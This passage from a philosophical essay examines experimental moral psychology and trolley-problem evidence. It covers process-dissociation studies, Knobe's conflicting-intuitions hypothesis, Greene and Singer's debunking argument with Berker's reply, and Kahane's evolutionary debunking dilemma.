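Ben and Ana respond equally to outcomes, but Ben is less troubled by harming people. He approves of 90 per cent of the worthwhile sacrifices and Ana of 60 per cent, so the usual measure makes him look far more utilitarian. He also accepts 40 per cent of the pointless harms, which a utilitarian would reject. When Conway's group applied this method to ordinary people, they found that antisocial traits went with a lower $D$ (aversion to causing harm), not a higher $U$ (response to outcomes). Approval of sacrifices partly reflected a real wish to reduce harm.

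This answers the charge that ordinary people who favour the greater good do so out of callousness. It doesn't show that they are impartial about strangers or would give up much themselves, so it doesn't undermine Kahane's finding about the two halves of the theory. The method also can't distinguish an aversion to harming from a simple preference for doing nothing, since either would lead a person to reject both kinds of harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a model that adds a third quantity to measure this preference. Using that model in 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that distraction increased people's preference for doing nothing but didn't make them less sensitive to consequences, which fits poorly with the dual-process account.

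*The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports two experiments, with 159 and 346 participants, in which people entrusted fewer tokens to someone who had approved of the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma. The size of the effect depended on whether the sacrifice involved personal force. A utilitarian can regard this as practical support for firm habits of refusing such sacrifices, since people who are not trusted can do less good. Because of this effect, people may also have a reason to reject the push in public, whatever they privately think of it.

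### Conflicting intuitions in one person

Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026) that on questions philosophers have long debated, most people have an intuition on each side and then settle on one. On this view, the 22 per cent of philosophers who would push and the 56 per cent who would not don't necessarily have different intuitions.

His best evidence comes from outside ethics. Suppose a town bans making music at home after midnight because of loud parties, and a woman hums to herself as she comes in one night. She has broken the rule as worded but hasn't gone against its purpose. When researchers gave people four cases about rules like this, most people followed the words in some and the purpose in others. Another study used the puzzle of a ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one while somebody builds a second ship out of the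 discarded planks. People split when they had to say which ship was the original. When the researcher let them answer that it makes sense to call both ships the original, most did.

For the trolley cases the evidence is less direct. Knobe relies partly on theories like Greene's, which say that everyone has both ways of judging. He also cites research suggesting that people who approve of a sacrifice still feel drawn to reject it. On this view, men may approve more often than women because they resolve the conflict differently, not because they lack the intuition against harming. Knobe calls the overall evidence for his hypothesis "moderate", which seems right, and admits that on some questions people surely have different intuitions.

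If Knobe is right, we can learn little from the percentages about what people find intuitive. A philosopher who would push the man off the footbridge has the same two intuitions as the majority who wouldn't, but she came to a different conclusion, probably after thinking about it for longer. A critic might answer that the majority's choice must at least reflect the stronger intuition. Knobe replies that something else may decide the choice. In a separate study of how people apply rules, participants followed the literal wording more often when they could win money by matching another participant's answer. The wish to seem trustworthy might play a similar role in the footbridge case, though nobody has shown that it does.

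The hypothesis also changes the arithmetic for judging evidence from cases. Ten independent verdicts, each three times as likely if utilitarianism is false, earlier gave odds of 59,049 to 1 against it. Suppose that each case also produces a pull towards saving the five, and that this pull is twice as likely if utilitarianism is true. Each case then favours the critic by only 3 to 2, and ten of them by

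$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The critic can fairly reply that deontologists also think it good to save five people, so they too expect people to feel pulled toward doing it. The pull is hardly more likely if utilitarianism is true. Deontologists believe the constraint against killing holds despite a real reason to save lives. Someone who believed that would feel torn on the footbridge, and so would a two-level utilitarian with firm habits against killing. Feeling torn is therefore weak evidence either way, but both sides can no longer argue from how many people share their judgment.

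Knobe limits his claim to questions that still divide philosophers. He doesn't expect people to feel torn about torturing innocent children. Critics of utilitarianism may therefore have a stronger example in Thomson's surgeon case, about which everyone she asked agreed, than in the footbridge case.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief's origin gives us no reason to think it true. Peter Singer used Greene's first brain study for this purpose in 2005, and Greene has developed the argument since. Put together, their reasoning runs:

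1. People judge the push worse than the switch because they react with alarm to physical, close-up harm.
2. They have this reaction because, for most of our evolutionary history, people could only harm each other at close quarters.
3. Whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch makes no moral difference.
4. A judgement that depends on something of no moral importance is no evidence about right and wrong.
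5. So the judgement against pushing is no evidence against utilitarianism.
6. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not come from a reaction of this kind.
7. So we should rely on that judgement, and push.

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that the argument doesn't need the brain scans. It depends on the third step, he argued, which no scan could support because it is a moral judgement. Singer and Greene reach that judgement by reflection, just as their opponents reach theirs. The first step doesn't need the scans either, because researchers can find out that people react to physical force by changing that detail in the story and asking them again. Berker added that the argument needs some assurance that judgements about the greater good don't also depend on irrelevant things or ignore relevant ones.

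Greene replied in 2014 that he had never meant to do without moral premises. He said science matters because it can show that our judgements depend on things we didn't suspect. If a judge gave longer sentences just before lunch, nobody would need a theory of justice to object, but it would take a study to discover the pattern. This is a fair defence of experiments, but in making it Greene concedes most of Berker's point about neuroscience, since the useful experiments in this case were questionnaires.

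We can also use those questionnaires to check how much the argument explains. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study the average rating was 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for the switch. The trapdoor needs only a lever, so removing the physical push closes half the gap between the push and the switch. Greene's percentages give a similar result, with 31 per cent approving the push, 59 to 63 per cent the trapdoor and 87 per cent the switch. The most obvious explanation for the rest of the gap is that the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley, which many deontologists think *is* morally important. A utilitarian can say that this reaction is a bias too, but then she needs a separate argument. She also needs one for the case of the judge who has an innocent man hanged, because the judge never touches his victim.

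A deontologist can accept the third step and still explain why force affects our moral judgments. Someone who can push a man to his death may well be more dangerous than someone who can only pull a lever, so people who rate the act may be partly rating the character of the person who does it. Mill himself insisted that judging an act and judging a person's character are different questions.

The sixth step is the weakest. Evolution would also have favoured a preference for saving more lives, at least among relatives and allies, because creatures that saved five of their kin instead of one left more descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits our alarm about pushing someone, it also casts doubt on the judgement that the number of lives matters. Greene has a better reason for trusting calculation here. He compares our fast reactions to a camera's automatic settings, and says that they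 work well in situations evolution or experience has prepared us for, but that we have no reason to expect them to work on unfamiliar problems. Although runaway trolleys are unfamiliar, killing one person to benefit others is not, and people have had a very long time to learn what usually follows from it.

### Whether evolution debunks the badness of pain

Kahane took the difficulty about origins further in 2011. He pointed out that evolutionary debunking arguments all rely on the claim that natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true. If that is enough to discredit a moral belief, it discredits every moral belief that evolution explains. The belief that pain is bad has one of the plainest evolutionary explanations, since an animal that didn't mind being burnt would not live long. Yet utilitarians need this belief more than almost any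 other, because they judge actions partly by the pain they cause.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that evolution explains much, including why fire hurts and sugar tastes good. But they deny that our knowledge that pain is bad depends on an evolved belief. They argue that anyone in agony is directly aware of what it is like and can judge from that experience that it is bad. They think evolution can hardly explain equal concern for everyone, and they trace it to our general ability to reason. That ability evolved because it was useful, but people can also apply it to things that had no evolutionary use, such as advanced mathematics.

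Their answer about pain is plausible, but it doesn't obviously help the deontologist. She can say that the wrongness of pushing the man is just as evident to her, but she doesn't experience that wrongness the way a person in agony experiences pain.

In "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014), Kahane posed a dilemma that helps the egoist, against whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer originally aimed their argument. If evolution discredits our special concern for ourselves and our families, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad. If some defence saves that conviction, the same defence may save the special concern. For example, a man with toothache seems to be aware that his own pain matters to *him* in a way that a stranger's does not. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that he is aware only that the pain is bad, and that its being his adds nothing. The egoist will answer that this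 assumes the very point in dispute. Kahane advised utilitarians to stop using evolutionary arguments altogether.

Even if the argument works against egoism and favouritism, it does not undermine moral constraints. The man on the footbridge and the five people on the track are all strangers. Someone who refuses to push him is not favouring herself or her relatives, and she can agree that his good matters no more than anyone else's. To debunk her refusal, a utilitarian has to explain the ban on killing in some other way, such as by saying that groups whose members don't kill one another cooperate better. That is probably true, but better cooperation is also the utilitarian's own reason for wanting people to keep the ban.
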